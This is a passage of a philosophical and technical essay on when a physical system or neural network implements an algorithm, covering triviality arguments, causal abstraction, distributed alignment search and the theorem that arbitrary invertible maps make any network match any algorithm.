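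Shagrir largely accepts this and holds that anyone who still thinks rocks implement everything needs a new proof. Sprevak argues that the triviality arguments survive. Shagrir seems to be right about rocks and walls, but Chalmers's conditions rule out less when the computation is short. The lookup device stores the first pair of discs in two cells and the second pair in two others. We can map the first two cells to B1 and the other two to B2. If someone overwrote the first two cells with discs from a different input, the device would give the same answer that the algorithm gives when B1 changes accordingly. So the device meets all of Chalmers's conditions, and its records stay manageable because the computation ends almost at once. Many neural networks also finish in a small, fixed number of steps.

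One can accept that the device carries out the three-step algorithm in a thin sense. Or one can add a condition that Chalmers suggests for the exploding systems, that a uniform causal mechanism should underlie each formal transition. The device has separate list entries for 0, 1 and 1, 0, which lead to the same answers only because whoever wrote the list made them agree. In the hand-built equality network, the two units for the first pair have identical weights into the next layer, so a difference in either direction has the same effect on later layers. This seems to be the difference the condition is meant to capture, though Chalmers admits that it isn't obvious how to state the condition in detail.

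The requirement of separate regions, however, excludes too much. A computer with virtual memory would fail it, because the computer moves a variable's value to wherever there is space. The trained equality network would fail too, because Geiger and colleagues found B1 only in mixtures of many units, after a rotation. But dropping the requirement would be worse. Chalmers shows that if components may correspond to arbitrary patterns across the whole system, implementing a CSA is no harder than implementing the corresponding automaton without components, and the earlier tricks work again. A satisfactory theory needs some weaker form of independence, which Chalmers leaves for others to find.

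Sprevak also doubts that CSAs can describe every algorithm faithfully. A Turing machine keeps its data on a tape and its control states in a head that moves along it. In the CSA version, both become entries in one list. The translation preserves which function the machine computes but loses the distinction between control and data, which is part of how the machine computes that function.

### Natural groupings

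If odd groupings such as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" cause the trouble, one remedy is to ban them. According to Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Peter Godfrey-Smith requires each component to correspond to an independent part of the system and the physical states grouped under one value to be physically similar. In a rock, all seven collections are very much alike, so "similar" has to mean more like one another than like the states outside the group.

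Chalmers sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could serve this purpose. Similarity also fails as a criterion for the hand-built network. Its two units for the first pair hold 1, 0 or 0, 1 when the discs differ and 0, 0 when they match. The two "different" states belong together because of their effect on what the network does next, but each is closer to 0, 0 than to the other. A strict rule of similarity would therefore reject the grouping for B1, even though the network is a very clear case of implementation.

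Matthias Scheutz proposed taking the groupings from an established physical theory instead. Circuit theory, for example, already sorts voltages into types. Shagrir thinks this suits computer scientists, who can choose a theory with their purposes in mind, but not philosophers who want to explain minds without presupposing anyone's purposes. Interpretability researchers are closer to the computer scientists, but nobody has a circuit theory for trained networks. Thobani and colleagues try to get something similar from experiments by searching for the right class of maps between brains.

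Even ordinary groupings can leave more than one answer. Shagrir describes a device with two input voltages and one output voltage. A voltage is low if it is under 2.5 volts, medium from 2.5 to 5, and high above 5. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If medium and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
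| low, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The device is an AND gate on the first reading, giving 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate on the second, giving 1 if at least one input is 1. Both readings group neighbouring voltages, support counterfactuals and hold for every input. An engineer could wire many such devices into a machine that runs two complex programs of the same size at once. Chalmers accepts that one system can implement several computations, but then there may be no single answer to which algorithm it carries out.

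### Content and function

Shagrir, Sprevak and Michael Rescorla have all looked to representation to further restrict what counts as carrying out a computation. On semantic accounts, what a physical state represents helps determine which computation the system performs. A rock computes nothing, on these accounts, because its states don't represent anything. The device is an OR gate if it is part of a larger machine in which medium and high voltages both represent "true".

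Shagrir supports this by comparing two systems that share a structure. One is a neural network that places queens on a chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. It has one unit per square, and its activity settles into a pattern that solves the puzzle. The other is a spin glass, a magnetic material whose particles influence one another in the same abstract way as the units in such a network. It also settles as its energy falls. Physicists describe both systems with the same mathematics, but only the network counts as computing. Shagrir therefore argues that even if a match is enough to implement a formal structure, it is not enough for computing.

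A drawback is that computation now depends on representation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Theory of Mind* concludes that if there are no neural representations, the brain doesn't compute. The account may also be circular. In the equality network, we can stipulate that the inputs stand for discs and the output for yes or no, but we still have to explain why a pattern in the middle stands for "the first pair matches". Geiger and colleagues answer that the content of such a pattern depends largely on its causal role, and that identifying this role depends on which algorithm the network implements. If so, we can't use content to determine which algorithm that is.

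Gualtiero Piccinini appeals to function instead. On his mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to compute, and a rock has no such function. To find out which computation a system performs, we look at the task it performs in its surroundings, including what its inputs and outputs are connected to. If the two-way gate drives an arm that moves at any voltage above 2.5, it is working as an OR gate.

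Shagrir replies that the same ambiguity can arise in whatever the system is connected to. Another arm might move a little at medium voltages and a lot at high ones, and then we have to decide whether a little movement counts. We could settle this by specifying the physical movement exactly, but then a metal arm and a biological one could never take part in the same computation. Looking at external connections has a simpler limitation for neural networks, because it helps to fix inputs and outputs, which the three algorithms for the equality task already share. The algorithms differ only in their intermediate variables, which aren't connected to anything outside the network.

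### Is a match ever enough?

The simple mapping account defines implementing an algorithm as having a matching structure, and the rock is a good reason to reject that definition. A few philosophers still defend it (Shagrir cites Schweizer). Most others add conditions to the mapping, but they don't agree on a set that admits the trained equality network and excludes the lookup device. In *Computational Implementation* (2016), Rescorla gives up the search for non-circular necessary and sufficient conditions and treats physical realisation as a primitive concept, arguing that "cause" and "person" resist definition too. Sprevak finds it hard to believe that implementation could be a basic ingredient of the universe, alongside particles and forces.

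The claim that a match is necessary has held up better, because critics of the simple account mostly keep the mapping and restrict which mappings count. Shagrir accepts that a computing system must implement some formal structure, as long as this can be a neural network or a set of continuous equations as well as a conventional automaton.

Chalmers's conditions are causal, but they don't specify exactly which changes to a system test a proposed match. Geiger and colleagues specify these changes in their theory of causal abstraction. However, a theorem published in 2025 shows that the triviality problem returns for neural networks if any map between network and algorithm is allowed.

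## Causal abstraction, step by step

The theory of causal abstraction treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models and compares what happens when someone interferes with each. The theory isn't specific to AI, and *Causal Abstraction* lists applications to weather patterns, batteries and epidemics.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that determines its value from other variables. The three-step algorithm for the equality task has seven variables: the four discs A1 to A4 (0 for white, 1 for black), the judgements B1 and B2 on the two pairs, and the answer C. To run the model, we start with the variables that depend on no others and compute the rest in order. A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are its units, and its weights and activation function determine the rules.

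A hard intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant. If we hold B2 at 1, it stops depending on A3 and A4, and C indicates only whether the first pair matches. Giving the model an input is also a hard intervention, because it overrides the default values of A1 to A4.

An interchange intervention takes the constant from another run of the same model. We run the model on one input, the source, and record the value of an internal variable. We then run the model on a second input, the base, with that variable fixed at the recorded value. Suppose the base is white, black, black, black and the source is white, white, white, black. B1 is 1 on the source, so we run the base with B1 = 1. Since B2 is also 1 on the base, C becomes 1 and the answer is yes. The answer to each input on its own is no, so the intervention did not just copy the source's answer.

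Instead of using interchange interventions, experimenters could set a network's units to zero or add noise to them. But interchange interventions have the advantage of setting each altered variable to a value it actually takes on some input.

### The central condition

Geiger, Harding and Icard write L for the low-level model, here the network, and H for the high-level model, here the algorithm. They require that

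τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on the network, L_i is the network after that intervention, and Run gives the resulting values of all the variables. The function τ translates values of the network's variables into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result with τ. On the right, we translate the intervention with ω, apply it to the algorithm and run the algorithm. The two results must be equal for every intervention that ω covers.

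If they do, H is an exact transformation of L, a notion Rubenstein and colleagues introduced in 2017. The traffic light and its two-state description met a similar condition, but only for the normal sequence of lights. Exact transformation also covers what would happen if someone interfered.

Both functions may be undefined in some cases, since a network can be in states that correspond to nothing in the algorithm. But every state of the algorithm must correspond to at least one state of the network, so the algorithm can't contain values that the network is unable to realise.

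### Grouping variables

The simplest way to get an exact transformation is to group the network's variables and ignore some distinctions among their values. Each variable of the algorithm has its own group of units, the groups don't overlap, and a separate rule for each group translates its activations into that variable's value. If the central condition holds, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

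*Causal Abstraction* proves that any such grouping breaks down into three operations. For the hand-built equality network, which has thirteen variables, they are:

- Drop the four units of the second hidden layer and link their causes directly to their effects, which leaves nine variables.
- Merge the two units for the first pair of discs into one variable, and do the same for the second pair, which leaves seven.
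- Merge values, so that 0, 1 and 1, 0 both become "different", 0, 0 becomes "same", and the output becomes yes or no.

Merging values can improve an explanation as well as shorten it. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a bird trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson card, "because the card was crimson" is misleading, since it suggests the bird would have ignored a scarlet one.

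How much detail to drop depends on the question. Bubble sort, for instance, sorts a list by passing along it repeatedly and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. We can drop the individual comparisons and keep the list after each pass, or merge all the passes and keep only the original and sorted lists. Both are constructive abstractions of the full procedure.

### The hand-built network in numbers

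Of the four units in the first hidden layer, two compare the first pair of discs and two compare the second. The activations of the first two add up to a = |x1 − x2|, and those of the other two add up to b = |x3 − x4|. For black and white discs, a and b are therefore 0 for a pair that matches and 1 for a pair that differs. The second hidden layer contains ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output unit combines these four activations with the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

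output = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b)

An output of zero means yes, and anything above zero means no. Geiger, Harding and Icard print the last two weights as 0.99, but this must be a misprint. With positive weights, two differing pairs would give 1.98, and so the wrong answer. The formula for a larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction* subtracts both terms. (For black and white discs the network would work without them. They are needed when items can differ by unequal amounts, because |a − b| is then above zero even though both pairs differ.)

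The table shows the network's normal runs on the earlier base and source, followed by the interchange intervention on B1. For the intervention, we run the network on the base but give the first two units the activations they had on the source.

| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | B1, B2, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 (no) | 0, 1, 0 |
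| Source: 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 (no) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Base, with the first two units from the source | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 (yes) | 1, 1, 1 |

In the last row, the network's activations translate to B1 = 1, B2 = 1 and C = 1. The algorithm reaches the same values when we run it on the base with B1 held at 1, so the central condition holds for this intervention. The 16 possible inputs give 256 pairs of base and source. The condition holds for all of them, and also when B1 and B2 take their values from two different sources.

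The match would fail if we could set the units to any values. Suppose we run the network on the base with the first two units both set to 1. They are equal, so the translation rule gives B1 = 1 and the algorithm's answer is yes. But the later layers add the two units, so a = 2, the output is 0.02, and the network's answer is no. No input puts both units at 1, and *Causal Abstraction* leaves the translation undefined for states that no input produces. The match therefore covers only the states that the network can reach by itself, recombined in every possible way.

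### Describing the network differently first

Trained networks seldom keep one variable in one group of units. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both 1:

h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2

h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2

output = h1 + h2 − 1.8

The answer is yes if the output is above zero. This happens only for the input (1, 1), where the output is 0.08. The matching algorithm copies the first input to V1 and the second to V2, then checks whether both are 1.

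Suppose we match V1 with h1 and V2 with h2, and take 0, 1 as the base and 1, 1 as the source. Setting V1 to its value on the source makes both variables 1, so the algorithm's answer becomes yes. In the network, setting h1 to its source value of 0.60 and leaving h2 at its base value of 0.94 gives an output of 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network's answer is no and the match fails.

The weights 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, because the hidden layer simply rotates the inputs by that angle. If we rotate its activations back, we get two new variables:

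y1 = 0.94h1 + 0.34h2

y2 = −0.34h1 + 0.94h2

These equal x1 and x2. If we take y1 from the source and y2 from the base, both are 1. Rotating forward again gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28, and the output is 0.08, which means yes. The network does implement the algorithm, but no single unit holds either of the algorithm's variables.

A translation is a one-to-one re-description of this kind. It loses no information, so the original and translated networks describe the same causal system. A hard intervention on a translated variable usually corresponds to a more complicated intervention on the original network. For example, changing y1 while keeping y2 fixed requires changing h1 and h2 together.

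Geiger, Harding and Icard combine translation and grouping into a definition of implementation. A system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. The translation must come from a specified class, such as rotations or all one-to-one functions. The definition relates two causal models, so anyone who applies it to a brain must first describe the brain as a causal model.

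This gives a weaker form of the independence that Chalmers was looking for. The translated variables don't need separate physical regions (y1 and y2 both involve h1 and h2), but experimenters must be able to set them separately. Setting two different variables must have the same result in either order, and setting one variable twice must have the same result as the second setting alone. The digits of a number meet both requirements, even though they aren't separate objects like two units in a network. We can set the tens digit to 4 and the ones digit to 7 in either order, and a later change to the tens digit replaces the earlier one. "Flip this value from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0" fails the second requirement, because flipping twice restores the original value.

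### Interchange intervention accuracy

Few trained networks match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. (The general theory of approximate abstraction allows other measures.)

Suppose someone matches B1 with only the first unit in the hand-built network and overlooks the second. The first unit is 1 only when the first pair is 1, 0. The table shows whether the network and the algorithm still give the same answer after an interchange intervention on that unit. The second pair of discs doesn't affect whether they agree, so sixteen cases cover every possibility.

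| First pair in the base | Source 0, 0 | Source 0, 1 | Source 1, 0 | Source 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | same | different | same | same |
| 0, 1 | different | same | same | different |
| 1, 0 | same | different | same | same |
| 1, 1 | same | different | same | same |

The answers agree in 11 of the 16 cases, so the IIA is 69%. With both units, it is 100%. Guessing on a yes-or-no task would give 50%, so the one-unit alignment scores well above chance even though it misses half of the variable. A score of 69% would therefore be poor evidence that the unit represents B1.

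IIA compares only the final output, whereas the central condition compares every variable. If the base and the source are always the same input, the intervention changes nothing, so IIA measures only whether the network and the algorithm give the same answers.

### Learning the rotation

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds a rotation automatically. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a variable in it, a layer of the network and a number of directions, k, in which to look for the variable. Each training step then goes as follows:

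1. Pick a base and a source, and work out what the algorithm's answer would be after the interchange intervention.
2. Run the network on both inputs and record the activations of the chosen layer, h_base and h_source.
3. Replace the part of h_base that lies along the k directions with the corresponding part of h_source, and let the network finish its run.
4. Adjust the directions slightly so that the network's answer moves towards the algorithm's.

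If the columns of a matrix R are the k directions, at right angles to one another and each of length 1, the third step is

h_new = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The network's weights never change. Only the directions do.

Geiger and colleagues applied this to their trained equality network. For comparison, they also searched groups of neighbouring raw neurons. The table gives IIA in the first hidden layer for their three candidate algorithms. The last column comes from a network with 16 neurons per layer.

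| Internal variables of the algorithm | Best group of raw neurons | After a learned rotation |
|---|---|---|
| B1 and B2 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| B1 only | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| A copy of the first item | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The group of raw neurons closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73 for B1 and B2, so the three-step algorithm matches the network perfectly only after a rotation. The match was also limited to the first layer. In the second, the best score for B1 and B2 was 0.67. These results are the best of three attempts and were measured on the data used to learn the rotation, so they are stronger evidence that a matching rotation exists than that it works on new inputs.

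The 0.90 for "B1 only" is unexpectedly low. A rotation that isolates both B1 and B2 also isolates B1, so the "B1 only" algorithm should fit just as well as the one with both. Both algorithms scored 0.99 in a network with 32 neurons per layer, which suggests that the search sometimes missed the best rotation in the smaller network.

The lookup device stores all four discs and never compares them. The three-step algorithm is a constructive abstraction of that device too, with B1 matched to its first two memory cells, so the definition alone doesn't distinguish the device from the trained network. Geiger and colleagues therefore tested whether the part of the network's layer that held B1 could be split into parts that each stored one item. The matching part of the lookup device can be split this way, since each cell stores one disc. In the trained network, the attempt reached an IIA of only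 about 0.51, which is chance. The network seems to keep the judgement "same" or "different" and discard the items.

The same test had a different result for BERT, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" instead of "taxi". DAS found a perfect match with an algorithm that has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. But the part that held the entailment variable could be split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The perfect IIA had concealed that BERT was storing both words at that point, much as the lookup device stores discs.

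Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks that answered at random. It couldn't raise IIA at all in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. They conclude that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. Still, the result for large hidden layers is a reason for caution, because networks in practical use have very large ones.

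### Language models

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended DAS so that it also learns how many directions to use, and tried it on Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. They told Alpaca to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms, all of which would solve the task perfectly:

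- Check whether the amount is above the lower price, and leave the rest to the final step.
- Check the amount against each price separately, then combine the results.
- Find the midpoint of the two prices and see how far the amount is from it.
- Pass the whole price range to the final step as a single item.

The two algorithms that check boundaries reached an IIA of 0.85 or slightly more. The other two peaked at about 0.72, not far above the roughly 0.60 that a random rotation scored for them. This is good evidence against the midpoint and single-item algorithms, at least in the form tested. The experiment can't distinguish between the two boundary algorithms, because the simpler one is the other with one variable removed.

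Results on arithmetic have been weaker. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, and one of its tasks is to find the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, the intervention removes the carry, so the answer should change from 42 to 32. DAS was the best method overall. At its best layer in Llama-3.1 8B, DAS reached an IIA of 91% for the position of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, but only 65% for the carry. In the smaller Gemma-2 2B, it reached 35% for the carry, and some other methods did slightly better. The benchmark uses only problems that the model gets right, so ordinary mistakes in arithmetic can't explain the low scores.

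*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a much clearer failure. It used the extended version of DAS to look for the carry in four-digit problems, in two versions of a model from different stages of training. On new problems, the intervention produced the exact answer predicted only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other.

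A failure of this kind is hard to interpret. The search may have missed an alignment that exists, as Wu and colleagues point out, or the model may add without carrying. There is some evidence for the second explanation in Llama-3.1 8B. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the model represents a sum by its position on several cycles, with lengths such as 2, 5 and 10. For example, 14 is at position 0 on the cycle of length 2 and position 4 on the cycles of length 5 and 10. Separate clusters of neurons compute the position on each cycle. A procedure like this needn't have a variable for the carry.

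Feucht and colleagues mainly asked how Llama answers "What month is six months after August?" It could count round a circle of twelve months, or it could add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February. Earlier work had found that the model represents months in a circle, which made the first option plausible. They used DAS to find where the model combines its two inputs. Just before a block of neurons in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months to add, each with an IIA above 95%. Just after that block, the IIA for the starting month was about 80 points lower, and they could now swap the answer itself.

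This located the step but didn't show which algorithm performed it, so they moved activations between tasks. When they transferred the relevant part of layer 18 from a question about months to an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, such as 14, in over 60% of cases (counting some answers that were too high by 100). It never answered with a month. A model that counted around a circle of twelve would not have computed 14. Even when the model got the month wrong, as with twenty months after October, the transfer recovered the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of its errors seem to arise when it converts the sum to a month. The transfers are better evidence for the addition algorithm than the high IIA was, because the two algorithms would produce different results in this test.

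Researchers have also used DAS outside arithmetic. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies it to grammar in several languages, and *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses it to test whether differences in numbers and units affect a model's comparisons.

All of this relies on rotations, which can't capture every way of storing a variable. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, sometimes store a list by encoding each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's order of magnitude, and no rotation separates the positions. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no variable in a large pretrained language model that requires a non-linear map. But Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the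 BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team substantially improved on the benchmark's scores for locating variables, partly by using non-linear maps. A more flexible map may find variables that rotations miss, but it may also appear to find variables that the network doesn't have.

### A circuit that computes the answer too early

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that tests how far translation can go. It has the same four inputs as the three-step algorithm, and three other variables:

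- D1 says whether the first pair matches.
- D2 takes all four inputs and gives the final answer.
- C copies D2.

To translate this circuit into the original algorithm, let B1 be D1, let B2 be 1 if D1 equals D2 and 0 otherwise, and leave C unchanged.

| Input | D1 | D2 | C | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
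| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

B2 is correct every time. The final answer is whether the two judgements agree, so the answer and the first judgement together determine the second. The translation is also one-to-one, because B1 and B2 determine D1 and D2 in the same way.

Interventions translate too, but less simply. Setting B1 to 0 in the algorithm leaves B2 alone and makes C = 1 exactly when B2 = 0, that is, when the second pair differs. To get the same effect in the circuit, we have to fix D1 at 0 and replace the rule for D2, so that D2 = 1 exactly when the second pair differs. C copies the new D2, so the circuit gives the same answer as the algorithm for every input. The published description fixes D1 at 1, but D1 and B1 are the same under this translation, so D1 should be 0.

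So if the class of translations includes this one, the circuit implements the three-step algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept this conclusion. The algorithm correctly predicts what the circuit would do if the first pair counted as matching, and the translation specifies which changes would bring this about. In their view, people who deny that the circuit runs the algorithm are really noticing that the algorithm would explain it poorly.

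But nothing in the circuit depends on D1. If we change D1 and leave everything else alone, the answer stays the same, whereas changing B1 in the algorithm always changes the answer. A defender could reply that in the small network, h1 didn't play the role of V1 on its own either, and rotating the activations was legitimate. But the small network's output unit still has to combine y1 and y2. In the circuit, D2 already holds the finished answer, and the translation gets B2 by working backwards from it. The translation would work just as well if the circuit looked up D2 in a table covering all sixteen inputs. So it seems more accurate to say that the algorithm can be read into the circuit than that the circuit runs it.

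One could exclude the circuit by allowing only rotations. If D1 and D2 were units in a network, then after any rotation and swap, D2 would be the sum of one number from the base and one from the source. No cut-off on such a sum can test whether two judgements are equal. But the same restriction would also exclude the recurrent networks that store position as magnitude, even though they seem to keep track of which symbol goes where.

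## When any map is allowed, every network matches every algorithm

Rotations exclude some networks that seem to run the algorithm in question, and allowing more maps could include them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel, 2025) proves that if every invertible map is allowed, then under mild assumptions any network that performs a task matches any algorithm for that task. Putnam had reached a similar conclusion about rocks, but philosophers could answer him by requiring causal relations and separate components. The new theorem applies to a definition that already requires both.

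It makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- From every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
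- The network and the algorithm give the same output for every input.

If these conditions hold, each layer has an invertible alignment map under which every interchange intervention on the network gives the result the algorithm predicts. IIA is then 100%, even when several variables take their values from different sources.

The researchers proved that transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding, even though networks are supposed to discard irrelevant detail. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a trained equality network, ten times over, and never found two with the same activations. Training had only moved the activations of some inputs close together. In the third layer, the closest activations were about 0.0003 apart for inputs that agreed on both B1 and B2, and about 0.015 apart for inputs that disagreed on at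 least one.

### A map with the answers written into it

The hand-built equality network is small enough to show how the proof works. With discs of only two colours, the task has another algorithm:

- E1 says whether the first disc equals the third.
- E2 says whether the second disc equals the fourth.
- The answer is whether E1 equals E2.

This always agrees with the original algorithm, because both answer yes exactly when the number of black discs is even.

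As it stands, the hand-built network doesn't match this rival in its first hidden layer under any map, because the network violates the second assumption. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both leave all four units at zero, so the network behaves the same whichever we use as a source. The algorithm's behavior does depend on the choice, because E1 is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second.

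A tiny change removes the protection. Let the first unit compute ReLU(x1 − 0.999x2) and the third ReLU(x3 − 0.999x4), and count the output as "no" only if it is above 0.005. All sixteen answers stay the same. But a pair of black discs now leaves a trace of 0.001, so the sixteen inputs produce sixteen different patterns in the first hidden layer. We can then build a map as the proof does:

1. Read each input as a binary number, so that 0, 1, 1, 1 is 7 and 0, 0, 0, 1 is 1. Re-describe the four activations for each input as four copies of its number. Input 7 becomes 7, 7, 7, 7.
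2. Match E1 with the first copy and E2 with the second. Either copy identifies the whole input, so it determines the variable's value.
3. Take 7 as the base and 1 as the source, and swap E1. The result is 1, 7, 7, 7, which no input produces, so we can choose which activations it stands for. In the algorithm, E1 and E2 are now both 1 and the answer is yes. We therefore choose activations that make the network answer yes, such as 0, 0, 0, 0.002.

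If E1 and E2 can take their values from different sources, there are 4,080 such mixtures. Infinitely many patterns lead to each answer, so we can give each mixture its own pattern and keep the map invertible. The altered network then matches the rival algorithm perfectly in this layer, although it never compares the first disc with the third. We made that comparison when we filled in the table, just as whoever wrote the mapping did for the lookup device.

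The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer. It also covers infinite lists of inputs, because no list can contain all the real numbers, so there are always unused activations to choose from.

### From existence to learning

Proving that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so the four researchers reran the DAS experiments on the equality task with three types of map. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so they searched for the best raw neurons. The linear map is the rotation that DAS normally learns. The non-linear map is a RevNet, a neural network that can be inverted exactly. They trained the maps on 1.28 million interventions and measured IIA on 10,000 new ones.

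The equality network had three layers of 16 neurons and was more than 99% accurate. With rotations, IIA fell substantially in the third layer for both the three-step algorithm and the algorithm with B1 only. A ten-layer RevNet brought IIA close to 100% in every layer, which removed the drop that would have suggested the network works out B1 and B2 early and no longer keeps them in usable form near the end. In equality networks with random weights, IIA still exceeded 80% with the most complex RevNet.

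A second experiment is more telling because the researchers knew which algorithm was the right one for each network. The task presents three pairs of items, and the answer is yes if the first and second pairs both match or if the second and third pairs both match. One algorithm, And-Or-And, computes those two conditions and checks whether either holds. The other, And-Or, checks whether the second pair matches and whether at least one of the first and third pairs matches, and requires both. The researchers trained some networks to hold And-Or-And's variables in their second layer and others to hold And-Or's, then tested each network against both algorithms. The table gives approximate IIA for interventions on that layer.

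| Network trained to use | Right algorithm, linear map | Wrong algorithm, linear map | Wrong algorithm, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | 1.00 | 0.75 | almost 1.00 |
| And-Or | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Rotations identified the right algorithm both times, but with the RevNet the difference between the algorithms almost disappeared. The theorem predicts this for networks that solve the task, but here an ordinary training procedure found the maps.

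### Matches in networks that cannot do the task

The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training, on indirect object identification. Given "Amina and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Amina". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. It picks the second name for ABAB and the first name for ABBA.

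Of the four model sizes tested, only the two larger ones, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet with a RevNet, IIA reached 100% for all four sizes before training, when their weights were random. For the two smaller models, IIA was lower after training than before. The researchers suggest that late in training these models' activations become concentrated in a few directions, which makes information harder for the map to extract.

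An explanation of how a network solves a problem makes sense only if the network solves it. A language model with random weights can't identify indirect objects, so it can't be running an algorithm that does. If it still scores 100%, the skill must come from the map, which the researchers trained on the algorithm's answers. The proof shows that when the base and the source differ, swapping a variable produces a mixture that the map can send to any activations that give the desired answer, whatever the network would have answered on its own.

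Strictly speaking, the algorithm is not an abstraction of such a network, because the central condition also covers ordinary runs, and the network gets those wrong. IIA doesn't reflect these errors because it counts only runs with an intervention. First checking that the network does the task would catch this problem, but it wouldn't have ruled out the networks that matched the wrong algorithm, since they all did their task almost perfectly.

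The method in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) also learns a small set of directions to swap, but it takes the expected answers from the frozen model instead of an outside algorithm. On the MIB benchmark, it did about as well as alignment with supplied answers. On science questions, it tracked the model's own answers better than directions trained on the correct ones. This should make it harder for a map to add an ability the model lacks. It helps less when the model is already right, because the model's answers then match the algorithm's.

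One follow-up suggests that the maps for random models contained memorised detail. In the main experiment, the training and test sentences could share names. When the researchers used different names in each set, they found no map that worked on the random 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model, the RevNet still reached a perfect score on the new names, and rotations did reasonably well. This follow-up covered only one model and one task.

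### Too weak or too strong

In the experiments with Pythia, IIA also depended on the complexity of the map. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet gave a near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect score only as training advanced. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

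The researchers share the intuition that rotations reveal what the model really does, but say they can't justify it formally. IIA under rotations was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task.

The resulting problem is called the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we will miss any variable that a network stores in some other way, like the recurrent networks that store position as magnitude, but if we allow any map, we will find every variable we look for. Causal abstraction gives no principled way to choose a class of maps between these extremes. We also can't simply use it to test whether networks store variables linearly, because we have to choose a class of maps before we can run the test.

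Researchers had already debated this issue with probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the variable itself. Researchers proposed controls for memorisation and ways to trade accuracy against complexity, but never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. Interventions were supposed to settle the matter because they test whether the network uses the information, but they no longer test this when the map is flexible enough.

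Requiring each variable to have its own place doesn't rule out such maps either. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) requires this because exact agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where a variable is represented. But the map in the proof meets this requirement, since E1 and E2 each have their own coordinate.

### Linear maps can also invent a variable

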